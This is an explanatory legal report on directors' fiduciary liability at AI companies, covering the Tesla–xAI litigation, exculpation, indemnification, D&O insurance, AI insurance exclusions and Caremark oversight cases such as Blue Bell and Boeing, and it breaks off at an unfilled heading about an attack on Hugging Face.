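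### Tesla's shareholders and xAI

In 2023 Musk founded xAI, now part of SpaceX, while he was Tesla's chief executive and a director. In June 2024 two groups of shareholders, led by Rhode Island's public employees' pension fund and a pension fund for Cleveland bakers and teamsters, sued on Tesla's behalf. The Delaware Court of Chancery's *In re Tesla, Inc. Derivative Litigation* (2026) sets out their allegations that Musk took a business opportunity that belonged to Tesla, hired its employees to work at xAI, diverted microchips from Tesla to xAI and Twitter, and used Tesla's data to develop xAI's products. They also accuse the other directors of failing to stop him.

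The main claim rests on the corporate opportunity doctrine, part of the duty of loyalty. A director or officer may not take an opportunity for themselves if it falls within the company's line of business, the company could afford it and has a real interest in it, and taking it would put them in conflict with the company. In the classic case, *Guth v. Loft* (1939), the president of a sweets and soft drinks company acquired Pepsi-Cola for himself, partly with the company's money and staff. The Delaware Supreme Court made him hand over his Pepsi shares.

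The shareholders can point out that Tesla was already building AI for cars and robots. In January 2024 Musk wrote that he would rather build AI products outside Tesla unless he had about 25% of its votes, which suggests he thought Tesla could have built them. Musk could answer that a chatbot company is a different business from a car maker and needed different investors. He has also said that the chips would have sat in a warehouse because Tesla had nowhere to install them.

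The business judgment rule would help Musk little against the main claim, because it protects decisions that a board makes for the company, and he founded xAI for himself. If Tesla's disinterested directors had learned all the facts in 2023 and decided that Tesla should not enter the business, a court would probably have respected their decision. But the rule does not apply if they never considered the question.

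No court had reached these questions by April 2026, because the two sides were still disputing which court should hear the case. In April 2024, Tesla announced that it would ask shareholders to approve a move to Texas and a bylaw sending all derivative suits to Texas courts. The shareholders filed their suits shortly before the vote, one of them only hours before. Holders of 63% of Tesla's shares then approved the move and the bylaw.

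Vice Chancellor Bonnie David dismissed the suits on April 13, 2026. The shareholders argued that the old bylaw, which required them to sue in Delaware, still applied because it was in force when they filed. She held that they had never had a permanent right to any particular court, and that they knew of the coming change before they sued. She also declined to compare the merits of Texas and Delaware law. The difference matters to the shareholders because Texas now lets companies restrict derivative suits, as Bloomberg Law's *Musk Move to Shift Tesla Cases to Texas Puts Pressure on Delaware* (2026) explains. Tesla concedes that Delaware's fiduciary law governs what its directors did before the move, so a Texas judge would have to apply it to the founding of xAI.

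In the latest reported step, the shareholders appealed to the Delaware Supreme Court on May 13, 2026, according to Bloomberg Law's *Tesla Investors Look to Revive Final Delaware Cases Against Musk* (2026). SB 21 exempts suits that were already pending on February 17, 2025, according to Mondaq's *SB 21 Survives*, so it does not apply to these suits for now. If the shareholders lose the appeal and file new suits in Texas, the defendants could argue that the exemption does not cover them.

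Musk's companies have since become more entangled. In January 2026 Tesla agreed to invest about $2 billion in xAI. Electrek's *Tesla invests $2 billion in Elon Musk’s xAI cash furnace* (2026) reports that Tesla described the terms as consistent with those other investors had accepted. In an entire fairness case, such terms would be good evidence that the price was fair, but they would not show that Tesla needed the investment or that anyone bargained on its behalf. Law360's *SpaceX, Tesla Special Committees Review Potential Merger* reports that in October 2026 SpaceX formed a special committee to consider merging with Tesla, and Tesla formed one to explore closer ties with SpaceX. Texas law will govern both boards' decisions.

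### Why courts defer

People who know that a disaster happened tend to think it was easy to foresee. A judge who reads a safety report after an accident will notice the paragraph that predicted it, but the board may have read forty other warnings about accidents that never happened. Delaware judges are aware of this problem. At an April 2026 hearing about a company's investment in SpaceX, Justice Abigail LeGrow worried that one side's argument required "a hindsight bias that we don't typically apply" to the duty of care, according to Bloomberg Law's *SpaceX Investment Disclosures Fight Scrutinized in Delaware* (2026).

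Judges also know less about business than directors do. Even the specialist judges on the Court of Chancery don't choose chip suppliers or decide when a model is ready for release. They can determine more reliably whether a director read a report or owned shares in a supplier than whether a business decision was sound, and the rule focuses them on questions of the first kind.

The third reason is that the threat of liability would make directors more cautious than shareholders want. An investor with shares in 500 companies wants each of them to take good gambles, because the successes should outweigh the failures. But in *Gagliardi v. TriFoods* (1996), Chancellor William Allen observed that directors receive only a small part of the gains from a risky project, so even a small chance of having to pay for the whole loss would make them too cautious. A director who earns $400,000 a year and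 faces a 1% chance of owing $1 billion would be wise to vote against almost anything ambitious, and the shareholders would lose the profits they invested for.

### When outsiders bear the loss

This last argument assumes that the people who gain from the gamble also bear its losses. Advanced AI may break that assumption. Suppose a board is deciding whether to release a powerful model, with these invented figures:

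| | 90% chance: success | 10% chance: disaster | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shareholders | Gain $100 billion | Lose $500 billion of equity | +$40 billion |
| Everyone else | No change | Suffer $2 trillion of harm | −$200 billion |
| Society as a whole | Gain $100 billion | Lose $2.5 trillion | −$160 billion |

Releasing the model has an expected value to shareholders of $40 billion (90% of $100 billion minus 10% of $500 billion). Its expected value to society is −$160 billion (90% of $100 billion minus 10% of $2.5 trillion). A board that works only for its shareholders should therefore release the model, even though the release makes society poorer on average. The business judgment rule would protect the directors who voted for it.

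The figures leave out any benefit to users. If success also brought outsiders about $178 billion in benefits such as cheaper medicine and better software, society would break even. The objection is therefore strongest for models whose dangers are large compared with their benefits to the public, and a board may not know in advance whether its model is one of them.

Diversified shareholders might not want the gamble either, since they also own shares in the companies that the disaster would damage. In this example, if they bore more than a fifth of the $2 trillion, their expected gain would become a loss. But directors don't have to consider their shareholders' other investments. In *McRitchie v. Zuckerberg* (2024), a Meta shareholder argued that they should, but the Court of Chancery dismissed the suit because directors owe their duties to investors as owners of that one company.

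Defenders of the business judgment rule reply that regulation and tort law, which makes wrongdoers compensate the people they injure, should handle harm to outsiders. They have a good point about fiduciary suits, because abolishing the rule would not help the victims in this example. The directors made a choice that was good for shareholders on average, so they may have breached no duty. Even if a shareholder won, the damages would go to the company.

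Tort law is limited because shareholders can lose only what they have invested, and in the disaster they have already lost it. Even if the entire $500 billion went to the victims, $1.5 trillion of their losses would remain uncompensated, and a board that counted only its shareholders' losses would still vote for the release. Victims may also struggle to prove which model harmed them, or that its developer was at fault.

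Regulation can require tests or insurance, or forbid a release, before anyone is hurt. It also narrows what the business judgment rule protects, because knowingly breaking a safety law is not a lawful business decision. The strength of the reply therefore depends on the safety laws that exist when the board votes. Where there are none, directors can lawfully take a gamble like the one in the table, and a court will not second-guess their decision.

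## Do careless directors pay damages themselves?

Careless directors almost never pay damages themselves. *Outside Director Liability* (Black, Cheffins and Klausner, 2006) found thirteen cases between 1980 and 2005 in which outside directors of American public companies, meaning directors with no management job, had paid damages or legal costs from their own pockets.

Directors usually have three protections against paying for a breach of duty with their own money. An exculpation clause in the company's charter frees them from paying damages for carelessness. Under indemnification, the company pays a director's legal costs and, in some suits, the damages too. Directors' and officers' (D&O) insurance can pay when the company cannot. A disloyal director can lose exculpation and indemnification but still have insurance.

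### Exculpation

In 1986, a year after *Van Gorkom*, Delaware's legislature added Section 102(b)(7) to the state's corporation statute to permit exculpation clauses. The bill's synopsis, reproduced in The Lipton Archive's *Directors and Officers Liabilities and Indemnification* (1986), describes the provision as a response to changes in the market for directors' insurance, which people had come to expect before joining a board.

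A clause cannot protect a director from damages for:

- a breach of the duty of loyalty;
- bad faith, intentional misconduct or a knowing violation of the law;
- unlawful dividends or share repurchases; or
- a transaction that gave the director an improper personal benefit.

Exculpation clauses cover carelessness, including gross negligence. Vick's *Cooking Caremark?* describes exculpation of directors as "ubiquitous". If a complaint against a director alleges nothing worse than carelessness, the judge will normally dismiss the claim for damages before trial. Shareholders' lawyers therefore try to allege bad faith, as they do in oversight claims. The clauses apply only to fiduciary claims by the company or its shareholders, so they do not protect a director from an injured user's claim that the director personally took part in a wrong.

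Since August 1, 2022, Delaware companies have also been able to exculpate senior officers, including the president, chief executive and chief financial officer, according to National Law Review's *Amendment to Delaware General Corporation Law Section 102(b)(7)*. Officers get less protection than directors because a clause cannot exculpate them in suits brought by the company or on its behalf (derivative suits), as California Corporate & Securities Law's *Delaware Now Authorizes Exculpation Of Officers, But On What Basis?* explains. Chief executives who sit on the board, as Anthropic's and Meta's do, are therefore more exposed than outside directors. If a chief executive carelessly orders staff to skip a safety test, a derivative suit can seek damages for that order, but not for a careless vote the same person casts as a director.

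### Indemnification

Section 145 of Delaware's corporation statute lets a company indemnify directors who acted in good faith. Open Casebook's *DGCL Sec. 145* explains that what the company can cover depends on who is suing. If an outsider sues, or shareholders sue directly for their own losses, the company can pay the director's legal costs and any judgment, fine or settlement. In a derivative suit, which is brought on the company's behalf, it can pay only the legal costs. Directors owe the damages in such a suit to the company itself, so if it reimbursed them, it would be returning the money they had just paid and they would lose nothing. If a court finds a director liable to the company, the company needs the court's approval to pay even the legal costs.

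Nearly all public companies promise to indemnify their outside directors as far as the law allows, and they usually pay the directors' legal bills during a case. An insolvent company may be unable to keep that promise.

### Insurance

A typical directors and officers (D&O) insurance policy has three parts. Side A pays directors' damages, settlements and legal costs when the company cannot indemnify them, either because it has no money or the law forbids it. Side B reimburses the company when it does indemnify them. Side C covers certain claims against the company itself. Companies can also buy a separate Side A policy, so that claims against the company do not use up the money meant for its directors.

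Directors' insurance policies exclude deliberate fraud and illegal profits. As Black and colleagues point out, these exclusions are narrower than the legal idea of bad faith. An insurer may therefore have to pay for a director who consciously neglected a duty, even though exculpation and indemnification are both unavailable. Delaware forbids a company to pay its directors' damages in a derivative suit, but allows it to buy insurance that covers those damages.

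### A hypothetical: $300 million in damages

Suppose an AI company has ten outside directors, an exculpation clause and $150 million of Side A insurance. Its model injures people, and the company pays them $300 million. A shareholder brings a derivative suit to recover that sum from the directors.

In the first version, the directors approved the release without asking whether anyone had tested the model, which was grossly negligent. In the second, they deliberately ignored repeated reports that the model was injuring people, which was bad faith and therefore breached the duty of loyalty. The shareholder wins at trial.

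| | Breach of care | Breach of loyalty |
|---|---|---|
| Damages claimed | $300 million | $300 million |
| Directors' legal costs | $4 million | $20 million |
| Exculpation | Removes the $300 million, and the judge dismisses the suit | Removes nothing |
| Indemnification | The company pays the $4 million | The company pays nothing |
| Insurance | The directors do not need it | The insurer pays $150 million |
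| Left for the directors to pay | $0 | $170 million, or $17 million each |

Few cases like the second would reach a judgment. If the directors settled before trial for $120 million, the insurer could pay all of it, the company could pay the legal costs, and the directors would pay nothing. The shareholder's lawyers would have good reason to accept, since ten individuals may not have $170 million. The insurer would also have reason to agree, because if it refuses a reasonable settlement within the policy's limit and the directors then lose at trial, it may have to pay the whole judgment, including the part above the limit.

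If a court finds that a director took secret payments from a chip supplier, however, the policy's exclusion for illegal profits applies, and the director has none of the three protections left.

### How often outside directors have paid

No public record shows who pays when a shareholder suit settles, so Black and colleagues searched court decisions, press reports and Securities and Exchange Commission releases. They also phoned senior lawyers at 91 law firms and executives at eight insurers and seven insurance brokers. Often one source remembered directors paying, but another explained that an insurer had covered the payment or that the "outside" director was really a manager.

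In some of the thirteen cases, directors paid only their own lawyers. For comparison, investors filed 3,239 federal securities suits against public companies between 1991 and 2004 alone. Ten of the thirteen cases involved failures of oversight, two involved disloyalty and one concerned the directors' own stock options. *Van Gorkom* was the only one in which directors paid after a trial, and the only oversight case in which the company was solvent. In most of the others, the insurance was missing, too small or in dispute. Some outside directors of Fuqua Industries, which was solvent, had to contribute to the settlement of a derivative suit for disloyalty because their insurer had gone bankrupt and the company could not legally pay for them.

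The count may omit a few small, old cases, but probably not enough to change the overall finding. More importantly, it excludes insider trading cases and payments by executives, some of whom did pay. It is therefore a good guide to the risk for an outside director of Alphabet, but a poor one for Musk or Zuckerberg.

Later evidence is thinner. The D&O Diary's *The Myth of Outside Director Liability* (2015) quotes the view that "the actual risk of out-of-pocket payment is low", but that view relies on the same study. Directors can still have to pay large sums for disloyalty. In 2023 Tesla's directors agreed to return about $735 million in cash and stock options to settle a claim that they had overpaid themselves, but they were giving back what they had received rather than paying for a loss they had carelessly caused.

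### Who paid in the best-known cases

Trans Union's directors settled for $23.5 million, of which the company's insurance covered $10 million. The Pritzker family, whose company had bought Trans Union, paid the rest and asked only that each director give $135,000 to charity. Van Gorkom paid this for several colleagues who would have struggled to afford it. The directors' own contribution was therefore about $1.35 million, even in a case that alarmed many other directors. Black and colleagues suspect that the gifts settled a disagreement over indemnification, since the shareholders had sued directly and Trans Union could lawfully have paid the whole sum.

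The directors of WorldCom and Enron, which both collapsed after accounting frauds, paid more. In 2005 WorldCom's twelve outside directors agreed to pay $24.75 million themselves, while its D&O insurers paid $35 million. For most of the directors this was reportedly a fifth of their combined wealth, not counting their homes and retirement accounts. New York State's pension fund, which led the suit, insisted on personal payments as a warning to other boards. Ten of Enron's outside directors paid $13 million, a tenth of what they had made by selling shares while the fraud inflated the price. They paid another $1.5 million over losses in employees' retirement plans.

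Neither group had stolen anything. They were exposed because both companies were bankrupt, the insurance was tiny compared with the losses, and investors were suing under a securities law that makes directors liable for ordinary negligence in the documents used to sell shares and bonds. An exculpation clause does not protect directors from such a claim.

Meta was solvent when its directors settled a derivative suit over privacy. Its investors alleged that the directors had let Facebook violate a 2012 Federal Trade Commission order and then approved an excessive $5 billion settlement with the agency to protect Zuckerberg from personal liability. The investors sought at least $7 billion, according to Insurance Journal (2025). The directors denied wrongdoing and settled for $190 million in July 2025, on the second morning of the trial.

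The Delaware Court of Chancery approved the $190 million settlement with Meta's directors in April 2026, according to Bloomberg Law's *Meta Settles Cambridge Scandal for $190M* (2026). The directors' insurance is paying, not the executives themselves, according to Outlook Business' *Meta Directors, Including Mark Zuckerberg, Agree to $190 Mn Settlement*. Meta receives what remains after legal fees and taxes. The court's *Notice of Pendency of the Action, Proposed Settlement of the Action* (2025) also lists changes to how Meta is run. Zuckerberg loses his authority to decide whether other directors have conflicts of interest, and a board committee will receive a quarterly summary of privacy problems.

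### Insurers and AI

In 2025 and 2026 insurers began to exclude AI from their policies, but some of the exclusions do not apply to directors' cover. According to Jones Day's *AEye on Coverage* (2026), Verisk, whose standard forms many insurers use, introduced an optional exclusion for generative AI in 2026, but only for general liability policies, which pay when a company injures outsiders. The exclusion could still affect directors indirectly, because a company without that cover bears more of the loss itself and its shareholders then have more to sue over.

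Berkley, an American insurer, has introduced an "absolute" AI exclusion for D&O and other policies. Its wording, quoted in Crawford (2026), *The Continued Rise of Generative AI Exclusions in Commercial Insurance Policies*, removes cover for any claim "based upon, arising out of, or attributable to" AI. The exclusion applies whether the company developed, deployed or merely used the AI, or is only alleged to have done so. *AI Exclusions*, an article in the trade magazine Rough Notes, names AIG, Chubb, Great American and QBE as other insurers that have developed restrictions on AI claims, though its list is not limited to D&O policies. But Crawford notes that some insurers have not adopted exclusions, and the law firm Haynes Boone's *Policyholder Playbook Episode 53* (2026) says companies may be able to negotiate the wording.

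Under Berkley's exclusion, a bank that uses a chatbot would lose cover for one group of claims, but a frontier developer would lose nearly all its cover, because almost any suit about its business would arise from the development of AI. The careless directors in the example above would still pay nothing, since they never needed the insurance. The disloyal ones would owe the full $320 million, or $32 million each, and would have to fund any settlement themselves. AI exclusions therefore matter most for oversight claims, where insurance is often the only protection left.

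A developer that cannot buy insurance for its directors has other options. Since 2022 Delaware has let companies insure their directors through a captive, an insurance company that the business itself owns, but a captive can only pay claims if it has enough money. In 2020, when Tesla considered insurers' prices too high, Musk agreed to provide its directors' cover personally for a year, which made them financially dependent on the man they were supposed to oversee.

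Going without insurance is risky. Some Silicon Valley companies tried it in the 1980s, hoping that nobody would bother to sue them. But according to Black and colleagues, shareholders' lawyers could not find out whether a company had insurance until after they had sued. Two directors of Ramtek, an uninsured computer graphics company, paid a combined $300,000 plus legal fees.

### What remains without damages

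Exculpation protects directors only from damages, so a court can still issue an injunction, an order that stops a transaction or requires the company to disclose more before shareholders vote. Injunctions work best against mergers and share plans, which companies announce weeks or months in advance. They are much less useful against a careless model release, because shareholders may learn of it only when it happens.

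Directors can also lose their seats, but only if whoever controls the election wants to remove them. Zuckerberg controls the vote at Meta, so he can keep a careless director even if most other shareholders want that director removed, and he can also remove a careful one.

Black and colleagues think the main threats to outside directors who do their job badly are lost time, aggravation and damaged reputations. They did not measure these harms, but the Meta case gives some idea of them. More than seven years passed between the first complaint and the trial. According to the Delaware Court of Chancery's *Stipulation and Agreement of Settlement, Compromise, and Release* (2025), the investors obtained over 1.7 million documents and questioned more than two dozen witnesses under oath, including Zuckerberg and nearly all the other defendants. One director, Kenneth Chenault, agreed to testify only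 after the investors asked the court to compel him. Four attempts at mediation, each lasting a day, failed. Reed Hastings, the co-founder of Netflix, left Meta's board in 2019 but was still a defendant when the trial began in 2025.

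## When does failing to oversee a company become a breach of duty?

Directors who fail to oversee a company properly breach their duty only if they act in bad faith. Shareholders have to show that the directors knew they were neglecting their job, which Delaware law treats as disloyalty. An exculpation clause therefore does not protect the directors. After a corporate disaster, an oversight claim is often shareholders' only realistic way to seek damages from directors who had no personal stake in what went wrong.

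Shareholders can bring an oversight claim in two ways. In a missing-system claim, they allege that the board made no real attempt to have legal and safety problems reported to it. In a red-flag claim, they allege that the directors consciously ignored warnings they had received.

### How oversight became a matter of loyalty

Caremark International, a health care company, faced about $250 million in criminal and civil penalties and agreed to plead guilty to mail fraud, according to Casebriefsco's *In Re Caremark Intern, Inc. Derivative Litigation*. Investigators had been looking into payments to doctors who referred patients to the company. Shareholders sued the directors to recover the money. The two sides agreed to modest changes to the company's compliance procedures and no damages, and asked the Delaware Court of Chancery to approve the settlement.

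Chancellor Allen wrote in *In re Caremark International Inc. Derivative Litigation* (1996) that directors must try in good faith to set up a system that tells them whether the company is obeying the law. Many lawyers had read *Graham v. Allis-Chalmers* (1963) to mean that directors needed no such system until they had reason to suspect wrongdoing. But Allen also held that only a "sustained or systematic" failure of oversight would show bad faith. He was assessing the strength of the claims to decide whether a settlement was fair. Caremark's directors seemed to have kept themselves informed, so he approved the settlement, under which they paid nothing.

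Allen treated oversight as part of the duty of care, but the Delaware Supreme Court moved it to the duty of loyalty in *Stone v. Ritter* (2006). AmSouth, a bank in Alabama, had paid $50 million in fines and penalties because its staff failed to report suspicious transactions to the government. The court ruled for the directors because the bank had a compliance department, the board received regular reports, and the directors had no warning that the system was failing. It held that directors are liable only if they know they are not meeting their obligations, and that plaintiffs can prove this through a missing-system claim or a red-flag claim.

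Suppose directors skim a safety report and miss a warning that would have alarmed any careful reader. They may have been grossly negligent, but they thought they were doing their job, so an oversight claim fails. If they instead tell staff to stop sending such reports because they would rather not know, they are acting in bad faith.

### Blue Bell and mission-critical risk

Charles Elson, a retired law professor, says *Caremark* made liability so hard to establish that nobody expected a board to be held liable, according to Bloomberg Law's *Blue Bell Trial Is Landmark Test for Corporate Liability* (2026). Elson now sits on the board of Blue Bell Creameries, the Texas ice cream maker. In 2019, the Delaware Supreme Court allowed a *Caremark* claim against the company's directors to proceed.

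In 2015, Blue Bell ice cream contaminated with listeria, a dangerous bacterium, killed three customers. The company recalled all its products and nearly went bankrupt, according to Dechert's *Delaware Supreme Court Reverses Dismissal of Caremark Claim* (2019). A shareholder, Jack Marchand, obtained the board's records and sued. He alleged that managers had received ten reports of listeria in the year before the outbreak and that the board's minutes for that year never mentioned them, according to VanHofwegen, in *Marchand v. Barnhill*.

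Blue Bell's directors argued that the company followed food safety regulations and that managers regularly briefed the board on operations. The Delaware Supreme Court unanimously rejected both arguments in *Marchand v. Barnhill* (2019) and let the suit continue. Complying with regulations did not show that the board itself monitored food safety, as Jones Day's *Delaware Supreme Court Reinforces Directors’ Oversight Obligations on Mission-Critical Subjects* (2019) explains. The briefings did not show this either, because managers chose whether to mention food safety. According to JD Supra, the court thought such a discretionary system inadequate where compliance was "essential and mission critical".

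A mission-critical risk is a legal or safety risk so central to the business that the board must make its own good-faith effort to monitor it. Examples are food safety for a company that sells only ice cream and aircraft safety for a company that builds planes. Directors can leave lesser risks to managers. Even when a risk is mission-critical, shareholders must still prove that the directors acted in bad faith.

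Judges look for evidence of monitoring in the records that shareholders can demand before they sue. Willkie (2019), a law firm, notes that Blue Bell had no board committee for food safety. The records also showed no:

- rule requiring managers to tell the board about food safety problems;
- regular time on the board's agenda for the subject; or
- discussion of the listeria reports in the minutes.

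When directors ask a judge to dismiss a suit, the judge draws reasonable inferences in the shareholders' favour. If the minutes do not mention a subject, the judge may infer that the directors never discussed it. A committee's charter can show that the board assigned it to monitor safety, but the minutes have to show that it did so. In CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Weil Gotshal Discusses Boeing Decision and Board Oversight of Product Safety Risks* (2021), the law firm Weil therefore advises boards to document safety oversight in a form they can give to shareholders. Delaware's 2025 amendments made this advice more important by largely limiting shareholders to inspecting formal records, such as minutes and board presentations.

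Marchand died in 2022, and his estate took the case to trial in February 2026. It was the first oversight claim to go through a complete trial. The former chief executive, Paul Kruse, testified that Blue Bell's leaders regularly reviewed inspection reports and that the board met monthly and kept detailed minutes, according to Bloomberg Law's *Former Blue Bell CEO Defends Safety Practices* (2026). Bloomberg Law's *Blue Bell Exec Says Then-CEO Rejected Testing* (2026) reports another executive's testimony that the company found possible listeria in its products in 2011, but that Kruse stopped the testing and sold the products. This testimony damages Kruse's defense, but it does not by itself show that the other directors knew.

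An analyst in Bloomberg Law's *Chancery Gets Curveball in Novel Caremark Trial* (2026) thought a win for the directors was "highly probable", even though their testimony about the reporting system had surprised the court. The latest reported step is an oral argument listed in the Delaware Court of Chancery's *Courtroom Calendar for the Week of July 27, 2026*.

### Boeing and the 737 MAX

Two Boeing 737 MAX planes crashed in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. In both crashes, a faulty sensor set off MCAS, flight software that repeatedly pushed the nose down. Boeing's shareholders sued the directors for the company's losses.

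Vice Chancellor Zurn (2021) let both a missing-system claim and a red-flag claim go forward in *In re Boeing Co Derivative Litig*. Before the first crash, the board had no committee responsible for aircraft safety and no regular process for discussing it. After that crash, the directors accepted managers' assurances that the plane was safe and did not order their own investigation. Zurn called the crash a red flag "that the board should have heeded but instead ignored" (Carrier Management, 2021).

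She also drew on public statements in which a director described safety oversight that the board had not carried out. Such statements suggest that the directors knew what they should have been doing. AI companies often describe their boards' safety work in public, and false descriptions could be used against their directors in the same way.

The directors settled for $237.5 million, which their insurers paid to Boeing. The settlement also required stricter reporting of safety matters to the board, at least three directors with relevant expertise, and different people as chief executive and board chair. The court approved the settlement in March 2022.

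### Officers and the McDonald's case

The Court of Chancery extended the duty of oversight to officers in *In re McDonald's Corporation Stockholder Derivative Litigation* (2023). Shareholders accused David Fairhurst, the head of human resources, of ignoring sexual harassment at the company and committing it himself. Vice Chancellor Travis Laster held that officers must watch for problems in their own area and report red flags to their superiors or the board. A head of safety at an AI company who hid failed tests from the board could breach this duty.

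Weeks later Laster dismissed the case. The directors had known about the harassment but had tried to deal with it, so they faced no serious risk of liability. They could therefore judge impartially whether McDonald's should sue Fairhurst, so shareholders could not sue him on the company's behalf. Shareholders in the 737 MAX suit lost their claims against Boeing's officers for a similar reason, according to Potter Anderson's *In Re The Boeing Company Derivative Litigation*.

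### Business risk: the SolarWinds decision

SolarWinds sold software that companies and government agencies used to manage their networks. In 2020 it disclosed that Russian hackers had hidden malicious code in an update that up to 18,000 customers had installed. Shareholders alleged that the board had not discussed cybersecurity in the two years before the disclosure, and that the committee responsible for it had received only one briefing.

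Vice Chancellor Sam Glasscock dismissed the suit in *Construction Industry Laborers Pension Fund v. Bingle* (2022), and the Delaware Supreme Court affirmed. He thought the reporting system was poor but did not find bad faith. The shareholders had not identified any law that SolarWinds broke by leaving its systems vulnerable. Without such a law, how much to spend on stopping criminals is a judgment about business risk.

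A similar distinction protected Citigroup's directors from liability over subprime mortgages. A later decision called business risks "shades of gray" and legal compliance "black and white". Directors may choose how much business risk to accept, but they have no discretion to let the company break the law. However, whether something counts as a legal risk or a business risk doesn't depend on how many people it could hurt. A minor breach of a reporting rule is a legal risk, while a lawful product that could shut down hospitals may be only a business risk.

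Whether a warning to an AI company's directors concerns a business risk or a legal violation depends on the details of safety statutes. A warning that a new model can help novices attack power grids describes a business risk if no law restricts the model's release, but it is notice to the directors that the release would be illegal if a statute requires safeguards that the model lacks.

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53), which took effect in January 2026, turns some business risks into legal ones. It requires the largest frontier developers to publish a safety framework, comply with it and report critical safety incidents to the state. A developer that skips a test it promised to run may now be breaking the law, when previously it might only have broken its own policy. A board that hears about the skipped test has therefore received a red flag.

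### Profitable lawbreaking: the Massey rule

Directors may not knowingly break the law, even if they expect the company to profit from it. The leading case followed a 2010 explosion that killed 29 miners at a Massey Energy coal mine in West Virginia. Shareholders alleged that the chief executive, who dominated the board, had knowingly broken mine safety laws to cut costs.

Shareholders in *In re Massey Energy Co.* (2011) tried to block the company's sale because it would end their right to pursue claims on Massey's behalf. The Court of Chancery refused to stop the sale but found the claims plausible. It wrote that a director cannot be loyal to a company "by knowingly causing it to seek profit by violating the law".

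Suppose an AI company could save $50 million by skipping tests that its safety framework requires. SB 53 caps penalties at $1 million per violation, so paying the fine would be far cheaper. Directors who approve this plan breach their duty of loyalty, even if the plan benefits shareholders. But a derivative suit recovers the company's losses, and if nobody is hurt, those may be only the $1 million fine and some legal fees. The directors would face large damages only if skipping the tests led to a disaster that cost the company much more.

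### The rulings of 2025 and 2026

Two recent decisions favoured shareholders. In September 2025 the Court of Chancery largely refused to dismiss claims that directors and officers of Teligent, a bankrupt drug maker, had failed to oversee compliance with Food and Drug Administration rules, according to Jenner & Block's *Delaware Court Denies Dismissal of Caremark Oversight Claims in Teligent Case*. The administrator of the bankruptcy plan sued in the company's name and so did not have to show that the board was unable to judge the matter impartially. If a disaster bankrupted an AI company, its directors could face a similar suit. In January 2026 the court let claims over sexual misconduct proceed against another company's directors and chief executive, as Bloomberg Law's *Chancery Ruling Could Encourage Toxic Culture Cleanup* (2026) reports.

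The most detailed recent ruling reached the opposite result. In January 2024 a door plug, a panel that fills an unused exit, blew off a Boeing 737 at about 15,000 feet, causing minor injuries to eight people. Workers had removed four bolts for a repair and never put them back. A government audit found 97 alleged breaches of regulations by Boeing and its supplier Spirit AeroSystems. Shareholders sued again, alleging that the board had ignored dozens of red flags.

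Zurn (2026) dismissed the suit in *In re The Boeing Co. Derivative Litigation* on August 13. The complaint devoted 95 pages to three years of safety reports to the board and its committees. Zurn saw these reports as evidence that the directors were doing their job. The board had discussed safety at every meeting, and its safety committee, which Boeing created after the 737 MAX crashes, had met at least 23 times in about two and a half years. The committee's work helped the directors win this suit. Larkin, Bookout and Bannon (2026), in *Delaware Court of Chancery Dismisses Caremark Board Oversight Claim Against Boeing*, point out that the board had also agreed to slow production for the sake of quality.

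Zurn had several reasons for finding no red flags:

- Many reports described business problems, such as an inexperienced workforce, and did not point to lawbreaking.
- Some disclosed government inquiries without telling the board what they were about.
- Others concerned hazards, such as debris left inside planes, that had nothing to do with the missing bolts.

Zurn was more lenient toward directors about false or mistaken paperwork. Reports in 2022 and 2023 warned that workers were still certifying manufacturing steps incorrectly, and the 2023 report acknowledged that the company's efforts had not yet produced meaningful improvement. Zurn did not consider this a red flag, because managers were still looking for causes and trying new remedies. Directors can therefore hear for two years that a compliance problem persists and still avoid liability, if they also hear about serious attempts to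 fix it.

The shareholders also relied on *Massey* to argue that the board had set production targets that Boeing could not meet safely. Zurn rejected this argument because they had not alleged that the targets themselves broke any law. A court would probably treat an AI company's hurried release schedule the same way.

### How often oversight claims succeed

Even when Zurn ruled for shareholders in 2021, she repeated *Caremark*'s description of oversight claims as "possibly the most difficult theory in corporate law" (Mondaq, 2021). At least seven such claims have survived a motion to dismiss since 2019, including those against Blue Bell, Boeing and Teligent and four others listed by Bloomberg Law. Zurn's 2026 opinion cites at least ten that judges have dismissed since 2020. Neither list is complete, so they do not give a reliable success rate. Surviving a motion to dismiss also doesn't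 mean that shareholders win the case, as the McDonald's case shows.

Claims that survive a motion to dismiss can settle for large sums because the directors then face years of testimony and a possible judgment. Cencora, a drug distributor whose directors allegedly ignored suspicious opioid orders, settled for $111 million, compared with $190 million at Meta and $237.5 million at Boeing. Blue Bell's $60 million settlement in 2020 came from a separate suit over the outbreak, and a judge ruled in December 2025 that the settlement had not ended Marchand's case, according to Bloomberg Law's *Blue Bell Set to Face Persistent Outbreak Claims in Delaware* (2025).

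### Are directors already liable for weak AI governance?

Lawyers often warn boards that weak AI governance already exposes directors to oversight claims. The warning is useful as advice, but it exaggerates the legal risk. Poor governance is not enough, because shareholders also need evidence of bad faith and usually a breach of some law. The likely results under current Delaware decisions vary a great deal:

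| What the board does | Likely result of an oversight claim |
|---|---|
| A retailer's board never discusses its lawful customer service chatbot | Dismissed, because this is an ordinary business risk |
| A frontier developer's board discusses a serious danger and lawfully releases the model | Dismissed, because the directors made a business decision |
| A frontier developer's board has no system for learning whether the company follows its legally required safety framework | Could survive as a missing-system claim |
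| The board learns that staff are skipping tests the framework requires and does nothing | Likely to survive as a red-flag claim |
| The board decides to skip the tests and pay the fines | Likely to survive under *Massey* |

To recover damages, shareholders would also have to connect the board's failure to the company's loss. If staff skipped a cybersecurity test and the model then gave harmful medical advice, a warning to the board about the skipped test would not support a claim over the medical harm. SpaceX's directors have more protection because Texas law presumes they acted in good faith and requires proof of fraud, intentional misconduct or a knowing violation of the law.

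The hardest case is a board that ignores a clear warning of catastrophe when no safety law applies. Either side could cite Zurn's 2026 opinion. She describes a red flag as a sign that a company is breaking the law "or otherwise headed for a corporate trauma", which could include a lawful but disastrous release. But she quotes a 2024 decision that requires "legal violations so obvious and material" that ignoring them is bad faith. *Marchand* and the 737 MAX decision do not settle the question because both involved heavily regulated products.

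In the SolarWinds case, Glasscock said that no Delaware court had imposed oversight liability for business risk alone, though he could imagine an "extreme hypothetical" in which one would. A case might be extreme enough if an AI company's safety team told the directors in writing that a model would probably cause mass deaths within weeks, and the directors refused to discuss it. They would be abandoning their job rather than making a business decision.

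## Could OpenAI's directors be liable for the 2026 attack on Hugging Face?

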